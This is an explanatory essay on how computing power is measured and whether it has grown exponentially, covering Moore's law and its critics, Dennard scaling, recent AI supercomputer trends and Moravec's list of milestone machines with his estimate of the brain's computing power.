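# Whether computing power has grown exponentially, and how lists of milestone machines are used to forecast it

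## How computing power is measured and what exponential growth means

Computing power is the number of standard operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a machine or a set of machines performs per second. It has risen by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s. Since the 1960s, engineers, economists and futurists have used milestone lists to describe that rise and forecast its continuation. These lists give the date, speed and usually the price of notable machines. Some of the best known are by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the economist William Nordhaus. Moravec and Kurzweil also charted their estimates of how many operations per second a human brain performs, and used the charts to forecast the year in which a computer would match it.

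The list-maker plots performance against year on a logarithmic vertical axis, where every equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. If the points lie close to a straight line, the list-maker concludes that growth has been exponential, meaning that the quantity grew by a constant percentage per year, and extends the line for as long as the forecast requires. *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), from Our World in Data, an online publisher of long-run statistics, uses the first half of this reasoning to conclude that the number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially since 1970, because it makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The article then lists the speed of computers, their energy efficiency and the cost of storage as related measures with a similar pattern. But these are separate quantities, and a trend in one is poor evidence for a trend in another.

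### What the vertical axis measures

Components per chip is the number of parts on a chip, mostly transistors. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that this number doubles at regular intervals, a pattern known as Moore's law. Operations per second measures the speed of one machine. Dividing that speed by the machine's price gives price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar buys, usually adjusted for inflation. Dividing the speed by the power the machine draws in watts gives operations per joule, because a watt is one joule per second. A fifth measure is the total operations per second of all machines, or of all machines of one type.

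Writers easily switch from one of these measures to another. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), traced how popular versions of Moore's law moved from components to the processing power of a chip, then to the power of whole computers, then to the price of that power, while keeping the same 18-month period. Growth in one of these measures does not imply equal growth in the next. Tuomi found that in the first decade of Intel's microprocessors, after 1971, transistor counts doubled about every 22 months, while the number of instructions per second took somewhat more than three years to double. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 44-fold increase and the second a tenfold increase. In 1998 Intel released two versions of its 300-megahertz Celeron processor a few months apart, one with 7.5 million transistors and one with 19 million, and the extra transistors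 were memory.

Recent AI supercomputers show how far the other measures can diverge over the same years. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over six years at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
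| Operations per second of one machine | 2.5× | 240-fold |
| Electrical power it needs | 2.0× | 64-fold |
| Cost of its hardware | 1.9× | 47-fold |
| Number of chips in it | 1.6× | 17-fold |
| Operations per second of each chip | 1.6× | 17-fold |
| Operations per joule | 1.34× | 6-fold |

Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost gives the growth in price-performance, about 1.3× per year, or fivefold over six years. The speed of the same machines grew 240-fold over that period. Most of the difference arose because owners bought many more chips, and more expensive ones. A forecaster who extends the speed trend is therefore forecasting growth in budgets and power generation as well as in technology.

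The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3× per year since 2022. Their performance per dollar has grown only 1.49× per year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

### Instructions, floating-point operations and number formats

"Operations per second" also needs a definition of an operation. Older lists often used MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a program, and the amount of work it does varies between processors. Tuomi pointed out that a million instructions per second represents very different processing power depending on whether each instruction handles one bit or a thousand. Clock speed, the number of ticks per second that pace a processor, is an even worse measure. Intel's 8088, a personal-computer chip, needed about 12 ticks per instruction on average, whereas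 processors around 2002 could complete three or more instructions per tick.

A benchmark avoids the problem of definition by timing a fixed set of programs. A group of workstation makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) in 1988 to develop such tests, and it released its first suite a year later. It had to revise the suite in 1992, partly because manufacturers had learned to tune their compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, to the test programs. Designers of such suites deliberately made new versions incompatible with old ones. Anyone who wants a series several decades long must therefore join scores from different tests and judge, at each join, how the tests compare.

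Most current lists use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. The figure depends on the number format, which is how many bits represent each number. A shorter format is less precise but takes less memory and makes the arithmetic faster. NVIDIA's published specifications for its Rubin GPU, a current AI chip, list 33 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, 130 trillion on 32-bit, 4,000 trillion on 16-bit, 17,500 trillion on 8-bit and 35,000 trillion on 4-bit. Part of that thousandfold range comes from circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, the main work in AI, and that work best with short formats. NVIDIA also quotes 50,000 trillion for 4-bit numbers, a "sparse" rating that assumes the chip can skip some of the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero.

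Developers mostly trained AI models with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade and have since been moving to 8. A list that switches formats as developers do shows faster growth than one that keeps to a single format. Two measures of the same product line can also move in opposite directions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the 4-bit speed of NVIDIA's B300 at 15,000 trillion operations per second, up from 10,000 trillion for the earlier B200, and its 64-bit speed at 1.39 trillion, down from 40 trillion. The B300 is therefore the better chip for AI work but much slower for a physicist who needs 64-bit precision.

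Analysts handle differences in number format in several ways. Pilz and colleagues use 16-bit speed throughout, and concede that this leaves out what companies gained from shorter formats. Using each machine's highest speed in any format would include those gains, but it would also overstate the useful speed of machines from the early 2020s that supported 8-bit arithmetic before developers used it widely for training. In its analysis of chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same result.

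All these figures are peak speeds from specification sheets. Pilz and colleagues assume that large training runs achieve about 40% of the peak on average. Peak speed can be a very poor guide to how well a chip runs finished models, because that also depends heavily on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. NVIDIA's H20 has one seventh of the raw speed of its H100 but performs comparably on some of these tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, by a measure that accounts for such factors, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× over one year, while its capacity in plain 8-bit operations grew 2.6×.

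### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity y grows exponentially if

y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/T)

where y₀ is its value at the start, t is the time since then and T is the doubling time. Whenever t increases by T, the exponent increases by one and y doubles. Taking logarithms gives log y = log y₀ + (t/T) · log 2, which is the equation of a straight line in t. That is why exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic scale, and why a shorter doubling time makes a steeper line.

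Sources often give a yearly growth rate g instead, so that y(t) = y₀ · (1 + g)^t. To find the doubling time, set t = T and require that the quantity has doubled:

(1 + g)^T = 2, and so T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

For growth of 32% per year, T = 0.693 / 0.278 = 2.5 years, or about 30 months.

Growth is superexponential when the yearly percentage increase itself rises, so that doubling times shrink and the line on the logarithmic chart bends upward. If the first doubling took four years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the quantity would exceed any finite limit within eight years, so a real quantity can follow such a pattern only for a while.

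A 32% annual fall in price is a 47% annual rise in the amount a dollar buys, because a dollar that bought one unit buys 1/0.68 = 1.47 units a year later. A price that starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction d each year is p₀ · (1 − d)^t after t years, and it halves in ln 2 / −ln(1 − d) years. At 32% per year, it halves in 0.693 / 0.386 = 1.8 years, or about 22 months. A common mistake is to treat the fall as 32% growth, which would give a doubling time of 30 months.

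Tuomi made this slip himself. He wrote that computer prices falling by 20 to 30% per year halve every 45 or 32 months, but those are the doubling times for growth of 20 and 30%. The correct halving times are about 37 and 23 months. The error matters because he was disputing the popular claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months. One study he cites found that desktop computer prices, adjusted for improving quality, fell 41% per year in the late 1990s. He converted this to a halving time of 24 months, but the correct figure is about 16, slightly shorter than the 18 months he disputed. His broader case still holds, because the same study's figure for 1976 to 1989 gives a halving time of about 42 months, and a rival estimate for the late 1990s gives 45.

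Small differences in doubling time become enormous over the periods that milestone lists cover. In 40 years, a quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion, while one that doubles every three years grows by a factor of 2^(40/3), or about ten thousand. As Tuomi puts it, a buyer on the slower path would need 100 million chips to get the transistors that the faster path puts on one. Doubling time also affects forecast dates. If a brain does a million times more operations per second than today's machine, matching it would take about twenty doublings, which is 20 years at one doubling per year and 60 years at one every three years.

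### Why a straight line is weak evidence

A logarithmic scale makes large errors look small. When Tuomi fitted an exponential curve to the transistor counts of Intel's processors from 1971 to 2000, the curve overshot the actual count for the 1997 Pentium II by about 70%. On a logarithmic chart of the whole series, that error is about a twentieth of the chart's height, which few readers would notice.

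A fitted line also averages over changes in the growth rate. Epoch AI fitted growth of 49% per year to the price-performance of AI chips sold from 2023 to the end of 2025. Price-performance grew only 6% per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. A line fitted in mid-2024 would have given a doubling time of about 12 years instead of 1.7.

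Other kinds of growth can also look like a straight line on a logarithmic plot for a while. Growth that will eventually level off is almost exactly exponential in its early phase, and mildly superexponential growth can look straight if the points scatter enough. A formal test that compares the exponential with these alternatives is more reliable than judging by eye. But no test can correct for a badly chosen set of points, and whoever compiles the list has a good deal of freedom in choosing them.

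A list of milestone machines might include the fastest supercomputers, popular personal computers or single chips, and a long list may switch from one kind to another as it approaches the present. Even a systematic search leaves gaps. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20% of the capacity it is meant to describe, since companies often keep their systems secret.

Each machine then needs a date, and there is more than one way to choose it. Tuomi's example is the 16-kilobit DRAM, a type of memory chip, which could be dated to 1976, when it first became available, or perhaps to 1983, when shipments suggest it was cheapest to make. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about 11-fold in those seven years. The industry's roadmap distinguished four phases in a chip's life: demonstration, market introduction, volume production and lowest cost. If a list-maker dates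 every chip by the same phase, and the delays are similar for each chip, the trend line shifts in time but keeps its slope. Any forecast date shifts with it. Using different phases for different chips is worse, because it can make irregular growth look steady. Tuomi complained that most charts of Moore's law do not indicate which rule was used.

Price is at least as hard to measure. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses purchase prices in 2024 dollars and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. A classic study of early mainframe prices in the 1960s used rents rather than purchase prices. Some machines have no market price. Epoch AI enters NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, including the profit margin, but enters the chips that Google designs for itself at roughly what Google pays to have them made. This makes Google's chips look like better value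 than an outside buyer would find them.

Finally, the list-maker must choose between typical machines and records. A record series includes only machines better than every earlier one, so it can never go down. This choice can greatly change the measured growth rate. The trend that Pilz and colleagues fitted to new top-ten systems, 2.5× per year, implies a nearly 300-fold increase between January 2019 and March 2025. Yet the fastest system at the end of that period, xAI's Colossus, was only a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the American government machine that led at the start. Measured between these two records, computing power grew about 1.9× per year and doubled every 13 months instead of every nine. The fitted trend excludes Summit, which dates from before 2019, and Pilz and colleagues note that several large machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend. They could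 not tell whether those machines really were the largest until 2021 or whether their data were missing others.

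## Moore's count of components on a chip

Moore's law began as a forecast about manufacturing costs. In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of the components industry. Fairchild was an early maker of integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of silicon. Most customers still built circuits from separate transistors, and an integrated circuit cost much more than the parts it replaced. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that he mainly wanted to tell readers that integrated circuits would become the cheaper choice.

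### The cost curve of 1965

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, examined how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a chip. For simple chips, the silicon and its package cost about the same however many components they hold, so adding components lowers the cost of each. But each added component also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the chip. As the yield (the share of chips that work) falls, the cost of the failed chips is spread over fewer working ones. Cost per component therefore falls at first, reaches a minimum and then rises steeply.

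A simple model, which is not Moore's own, shows how that minimum moves. Suppose a chip costs c to make, and a chip with n components works with probability e^(−n/m), where m is larger the cleaner the process. The cost per working component is then

(c/n) · e^(n/m)

The cost per component is lowest at n = m, where it equals about 2.7 · c/m. Halving the defect rate doubles m, so the design with the lowest cost per component has twice as many components, and each costs half as much.

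Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component. Critics were much more pessimistic about yields. At the time only 10 to 20% of transistors worked, and at 20%, only about three in a million eight-transistor circuits would work. That calculation assumes that transistors on the same chip fail independently and that yields never improve.

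The two minima, 10 and 50 components three years apart, imply a doubling about every 15 or 16 months, not every year. At that rate, the 50 components of 1965 would have become about 11,000 by 1975. Moore's forecast of 65,000 came from a second chart, which showed actual devices. It began with a single transistor that Fairchild introduced in 1959, continued through a few of the company's early chips, and ended with a chip of about 60 components that was still in the laboratory. That is about six doublings in six years, and ten more by 1975 bring the total to 2^16, or about 65,000.

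Tuomi objects that the article merges two different arguments, one about the chips with the lowest cost per component and one about existing chips. Moore explained in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that he treated them as one because the cost curve rises so steeply beyond its minimum that the most complex chip on sale could not be much more complex than the cheapest per component. In 1965 he also checked that a chip with 65,000 components was physically possible. Existing equipment could place 500 components along an inch, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square inch. He thought raising the yield would take engineering effort but no new science.

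### The slower forecast of 1975

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, reported that the most complex chips had stayed close to his forecast. His last data point was a new Intel memory chip, a charge-coupled device that stored 16,384 bits. Moore counted about two components per bit, or some 32,000 in total, half what he had predicted. His forecast of a thousandfold increase was therefore off by one doubling, or one year. But Tuomi points out that the chip was probably not the cheapest per component, and Intel soon withdrew it. The forecast was close for the most complex chips, but there is little evidence that it held for the cheapest per component, its original subject.

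In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then split the growth since 1959 into three factors, using the roughly 65,000-fold increase that yearly doubling implied.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger chips | 20× | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32× | 5.0 |
| "Cleverness" in circuits and devices | 100× | 6.6 |
| All three | 64,000× | 16.0 |

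Cleverness meant wasting less of the chip's surface, for example on the gaps that isolate components. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be compared in doublings, and cleverness accounts for about 42% of them. Tuomi puts its share too high, at two-thirds, while the management scholar Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, reports a figure that is too low, a little under one-third.

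The components in a CCD were already packed with almost no wasted space, so Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He rounded its share of past growth up to half and concluded that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two. His own numbers implied a slightly faster rate, since larger chips and finer lines alone had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. In 1995 he noted that actual growth since 1975 had been very close to that rate.

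Moore got the timing of the slowdown wrong. He expected yearly doubling to last until about 1980 because he knew Intel was working on bigger CCD memories. But particles from radioactive traces in the packaging material could erase bits in these memories, and Intel never brought the bigger ones to market. Growth slowed at once instead. Five more years of yearly doubling would have meant a 32-fold increase, compared with about sixfold at the slower rate.

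The choice of chips also helped make the line straight. Moore's 1975 chart has none from 1965 to 1968. Moore (1979), in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI?*, explained that hardly any product in those years came near the limit of what factories could make. Large sections of a computer needed more connecting wires than a chip's package could carry, and each section tended to be unique, so manufacturers could not sell it in quantity. Calculators and memory chips later gave manufacturers complex products with a mass market. Moore described his curve as an upper envelope, with most new chips well below it. Many of the chips that Intel introduced in 1977 and 1978 had a tenth or a hundredth of the number of components shown by the curve.

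Mollick argues that a chart with the missing years filled in would look much less regular. He also thinks the public lost sight of Moore's qualifications in 1977, when Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted the chart in *Science* and *Scientific American* with a caption that no longer limited it to complex circuits. Mollick tested the trend himself on later memory chips, which are similar enough to compare directly. Across 43 chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months, and this exponential trend explained 76% of the variation.

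### Where the 18 months came from

Moore told Engineer Live, a trade publication, that the best-known version of his law, in which computing power doubles every 18 months, probably came from his Intel colleague Dave House. Moore said House had combined the two-year doubling of components with the rise in clock speed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* dates House's version to around 1975 and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it.

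The 18-month figure can be reconstructed by assuming that a processor's speed is proportional to its transistor count times its clock speed, so that the doublings from each add up. Transistor counts double every two years, which contributes half a doubling per year. An 18-month doubling time requires two-thirds of a doubling per year, so clock speed has to supply the remaining sixth by doubling every six years. Tuomi argues that clock speeds rose too slowly in the 1980s to produce the 18-month figure. Yet he also reports that they grew about fourfold in the first decade of personal computers, a doubling every five years, which is more than enough. The weakness is instead the assumption of proportionality. Intel's processors gained speed more slowly than they gained transistors, because an extra transistor does not add a fixed amount of speed.

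### Tuomi's test and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi tested the transistor version of Moore's law on nearly all of Intel's processors up to the late 1990s. Growth was irregular in the first decade, with a doubling time of 22 months. The doubling time rose to about 33 months after Intel introduced its 80386 family in the mid-1980s, and to about 54 months for the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II of the 1990s. He concluded that Moore's law "never was valid".

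Ray Kurzweil replied in 2003 that transistor counts had doubled 13 times in 26 years, or once every two years, and that Tuomi should not have counted the weaker models that Intel sold alongside its best ones. (They also argued about Kurzweil's century-long chart of computation per dollar.)

Tuomi's data support Kurzweil on the average rate. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24 to 25 months. Growth looks slower in Tuomi's later periods partly because he included every variant. Intel released 18 versions of the Pentium II alone, and a fitted line flattens when many new models have no more transistors than older ones. His third period also stops just before a jump from 7.5 million transistors to 28 million, most of which came from memory that Intel had moved onto the processor chip.

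Moore's forecasts of 1975 and 1979 were about the most complex chips on sale, so Kurzweil was right to leave out the weaker models when testing those forecasts. A test of how quickly ordinary processors changed would need to include them. However, Kurzweil's 13 doublings establish only an average rate, which is compatible with the long pauses and sudden jumps in Tuomi's data.

Tuomi's strongest result is against the 18-month version of Moore's law. If transistor counts had doubled every 18 months from 1971, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors instead of 42 million. Doubling every two years predicts 52 million, only about a quarter too many after 29 years. The verdict "never was valid" is therefore too strong for Moore's two-year forecast.

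### Dennard scaling and why clock speeds stopped rising

For about three decades, shrinking transistors made them faster without making chips much hotter. Moore noted in 1965 that a smaller circuit could run faster at the same power per unit area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to achieve this systematically, by reducing a transistor's dimensions and voltage in the same proportion. Their method became known as Dennard scaling.

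If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, each transistor takes up about half the area, so twice as many fit on the same chip. Charge also has less far to travel, so the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. The energy per switch is proportional to C · V², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor stores per volt) and V is the voltage. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its former value, along with the dimensions. If the voltage falls to 0.7 as well, each switch takes 0.7³, or about a third, of the former energy. The left-hand column of figures below extends this calculation to the heat that each square millimetre has to shed. The right-hand column shows what happens if the voltage stays the same.

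| After one shrink to 0.7× | Voltage also falls to 0.7× | Voltage stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per unit area | 2× | 2× |
| Switches per second | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Energy per switch | 0.34× | 0.7× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× |
| Power per unit area | 1× | 2× |

By the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage at that pace. A transistor switches on at a certain threshold voltage, which must fall with the supply voltage for the transistor to stay fast. But lowering the threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off, roughly ten times more for each tenth of a volt. Current also began to leak through the insulating layer inside each transistor, which Moore's 2006 retrospective describes as only a couple of molecules thick in the 90-nanometre generation of the early 2000s. Intel was developing a replacement material that cut this second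 kind of leakage a hundredfold, but it did not solve the leakage caused by lower threshold voltages.

With the voltage nearly fixed, chips that were both denser and faster would have overheated, so between about 2004 and 2006 manufacturers largely gave up on raising clock speeds. A typical personal computer's clock speed had risen from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. It levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz, and today's fastest desktop processors reach about 6 gigahertz only briefly. Forecasts that had extended the earlier trend were far too high.

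Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps only as far as a program can divide its work. If a fraction p of the work has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If a tenth of a program's work must be done in sequence, two cores make it 1.8 times as fast, 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Doubling the number of transistors therefore no longer came close to doubling the speed of most programs. *Moore's Law, past and future*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, puts the growth of computer power at 50% per year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s and describes a substantial slowdown since. The slowdown affected graphics processors, and the AI chips that developed from them, much less because they mainly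 do many similar calculations that can run side by side.

### The growing effort behind the trend

The industry itself was partly responsible for the two-year pace. By Moore's account, chipmakers had long introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years, each with twice the density of components. Once they recognised the pattern, they began doing so every two years to get ahead of their competitors. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, describes how Moore and his associates promoted it to suppliers of materials and equipment, and set up industry roadmaps to coordinate the pace. Tuomi doubts that the law itself drove progress. He gives more credit to a series of outside inventions, from the calculator to the World Wide Web, that created demand for chips whenever sales faltered.

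Keeping to the trend took more and more labour and money. In 1979 Moore estimated that the labour needed to define and design a new chip was doubling every two years and eight months. By 1995 he was more worried about the cost of equipment. A typical machine for making chips had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. The newer machine processed no more wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) per hour, although each wafer had 16 times the area. The machines that print the finest patterns today cost more than $100 million each.

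*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates the number of researchers behind this progress by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014 it took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep chip density doubling every two years. Research productivity, the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain, had therefore fallen by about 7% per year, halving every decade.

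The exact factor is uncertain because some of that spending went to goals other than density. But even a considerably smaller factor would matter to anyone extrapolating the trend. The doubling time can stay steady while the effort behind it rises steeply, and the trend may slow when companies stop increasing that effort, even if physics would allow further gains.

### Density and cost at the newest generations

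Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation after a length, such as "5 nanometres". The names once reflected the size of a part of the transistor, but since the 2010s they have been little more than marketing. *Moore's Law, past and future* therefore measures density by the smallest area a transistor can occupy, calculated by multiplying the distance between neighbouring wires by the distance between neighbouring transistors. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and then grew slightly more slowly until 2009. A new design, in which the transistor stands up from the surface like a fin, kept density rising for about another decade. Density clearly levels off with the "2-nanometre" generation, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC introduced in 2025.

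TSMC's own figures also show a slowdown. The company puts the gain in chip density over its 3-nanometre generation at about 15%. At 15% every two or three years, density takes 10 to 15 years to double.

Cost per transistor is harder to establish. Intel, in *Moore's Law* (2023), defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". For decades the price of finished silicon stayed roughly constant, at about a billion dollars an acre by Moore's estimate, or 25 cents per square millimetre, so the price of a transistor halved whenever density doubled. By 2004 the average transistor cost about a ten-millionth of a dollar. TSMC does not publish what it charges for a finished wafer, so there is no firm public figure for its latest generation. But a 15% gain in density makes transistors cheaper only if the price per square millimetre rises by less than 15%, which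 leaves little room for more expensive machines and extra manufacturing steps.

The number of transistors in a product can still grow quickly, because manufacturers now mount several chips in one package. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a single chip. Its successor, the B200, has 208 billion, more than double in about two years, but they are split between two chips of 104 billion each, so the count per chip grew only 30%. Fortune (2024) was referring to the count on a single chip when it declared Moore's law "no longer valid". In 1965 Moore had suggested that building large systems from smaller, separately packaged circuits might prove cheaper. Putting more chips in a package does little to reduce the cost of each transistor, since two chips need about twice as much silicon as one.

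The industry's 2023 roadmap includes one more large gain in density from transistor design. Around 2031, manufacturers are expected to stack one transistor on top of another, nearly doubling the number per unit area. The roadmap includes no further shrinking after that, and any additional density would have to come from building several layers of circuits on the same wafer.

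## Moravec's list of machines and his forecast of brain-equivalent hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tracked computing power per dollar instead of components per chip, which let him extend the trend back to before the transistor. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated how much computing the brain does, compared this with a list of machines going back to the 1890s, and concluded that $1,000 would buy matching hardware in the 2020s. He used the same material in his book *Robot*.

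### The machines and how he rated them

The appendix to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* has about 130 entries, from calculation by hand to a 1997 Gateway personal computer. For each, Moravec recorded the year, the price, the price in 1997 dollars, the memory and the speed in MIPS. He then divided the speed by the price.

| Entry | Year | Price in 1997 dollars | MIPS | MIPS per $1,000 |
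| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation by hand | 1892 | $142,000 | 0.000000012 | 8.4 × 10^−11 |
| Zuse-3 (relays) | 1941 | $499,000 | 0.000002 | 4.1 × 10^−9 |
| EDSAC (vacuum tubes) | 1949 | $571,000 | 0.0026 | 4.5 × 10^−6 |
| DEC PDP-10 | 1968 | $2.2 million | 0.66 | 0.0003 |
| Commodore 64 | 1982 | $750 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Gateway G6-200 | 1997 | $2,950 | 350 | 119 |

Moravec needed an abstract measure to rate a clerk with a pencil on the same scale as a PC. He had proposed one in an earlier essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978). If a machine can move from its present state to any of N equally likely next states, the step produces log₂ N bits of information. Dividing by the time the step takes gives the machine's power in bits per second.

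Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, gives the formula that Moravec derived from this idea:

power ∝ (6 + log₂ memory + word length) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The first bracket is the number of bits involved in one operation. The second is the average time per operation for a program that does seven additions for every multiplication. A machine with 32-bit words and 1,024 bits of memory scores 6 + 10 + 32 = 48 bits per operation. If it adds in one millisecond and multiplies in nine, its average operation takes two milliseconds, so its power is 24,000 bits per second. A constant then converts bits per second to MIPS, so that the VAX-11/780, a 1977 minicomputer, rates exactly 1. Moravec used benchmark scores instead for recent machines, and wrote in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that different benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor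 of two.

The formula covers only adding and multiplying, whereas benchmarks time whole programs, so the ratings don't measure the same thing throughout the list. Nordhaus also found Moravec's data poorly documented and partly inaccurate. Some entries are odd, such as Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which was never completed but appears as a 1910 machine that cost $1 million. But MIPS per dollar rises about 1.4 trillion-fold from the table's first row to its last, or one doubling every 2.6 years. Even a tenfold error at either end would change that doubling time by less than a tenth.

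Over shorter periods, the choice of machines matters much more. Most entries before the mid-1970s are large computers, and nearly all after 1990 are desktop machines. In 1982 the Commodore 64, a home computer, offered 11 times as many MIPS per dollar as the Sun-2 workstation. A list that adds home computers partway through will therefore show faster growth than a list of workstations alone. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) reports that students in a computer architecture class at New York University supplied the data for 1987 to 1994.

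Moravec read three doubling times from his data: two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. His list supports a long-run acceleration, but not these exact figures. MIPS per dollar doubled every 2.6 years from EDSAC in 1949 to the best machine of 1980. The doubling time for the 1980s is 16 months if measured from the best machine of 1980 to the best of 1990, but 26 months if the starting point is the Commodore 64. From 1990 to 1997 it is between 16 and 17 months.

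The sharpest rise came in the 1940s, when engineers replaced relays with vacuum tubes. Between the Zuse-3 and EDSAC, MIPS per dollar grew about 1,100-fold, or ten doublings in eight years. By Moravec's own numbers, the Zuse-3 was only about 170 times as fast as calculation by hand, so he exaggerates when he claims that calculation had already become a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940.

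Ray Kurzweil later named Moravec's data among the sources for his own chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing*, so the two lists are not independent evidence.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's brain estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is unusually well understood and robot-vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports how the light in one patch of the image differs from its surroundings or from a moment before, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. Moravec assumed that this happens ten times a second and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

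1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second

The first calculation would be too low if the retina does more than detect edges and motion. But it has the advantage of relying on what the retina does, without assuming how its cells do it. Paul Hughes, a commentator on the paper, argued that tiny structures inside each neuron might raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his figure already included any such contribution, because he had matched the output of the whole retina.

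His figure of 100 instructions agrees with a measurement in the 1978 essay. A tightly hand-coded program on a PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to a million-pixel image. At the 0.66 MIPS in Moravec's list, that is about 105 instructions per pixel. However, the number depends heavily on the programmer and the machine. Moravec thought that the same job would take 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s in interpreted Lisp, which is convenient but slow, and that the components of far fewer PDP-10s, perhaps only one, would be enough if rewired for the task. The 1,000 MIPS therefore assumes expert programming on a conventional computer, and specialised hardware might need much less.

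Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is less reliable. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives a volume of less than 0.05 cubic centimetres. This shows only that a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is more than 30,000 times larger. In a later version, which the Foresight Institute quotes, he compared the brain's weight with 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina and got a ratio of 75,000. But standard anatomical figures put the area of a whole human retina at about 11 square centimetres. At Moravec's thickness, that makes the brain only about 2,700 times larger, and the estimate of its computing power falls to 2.7 million MIPS.

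Scaling by the number of neurons also gives a much lower answer. Moravec put the brain at 100 billion neurons and the retina at 100 million, a ratio of 1,000, which gives 1 million MIPS. The researcher Anders Sandberg raised this point in the peer commentary, although he wrote that Moravec's estimate might be too small, while his own figures implied that it was too large. Moravec defended scaling by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice as large, so he expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He conceded that the retina might not be typical. Its importance for survival and the need to keep it thin and transparent may have made it denser in computation than the rest of the brain, but that need may also have ruled out better designs.

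One of Moravec's two checks on the result compares memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, about the same ratio as in most computers. But he attributed the ratio in computers to what customers choose to buy, so it provides little evidence about brains.

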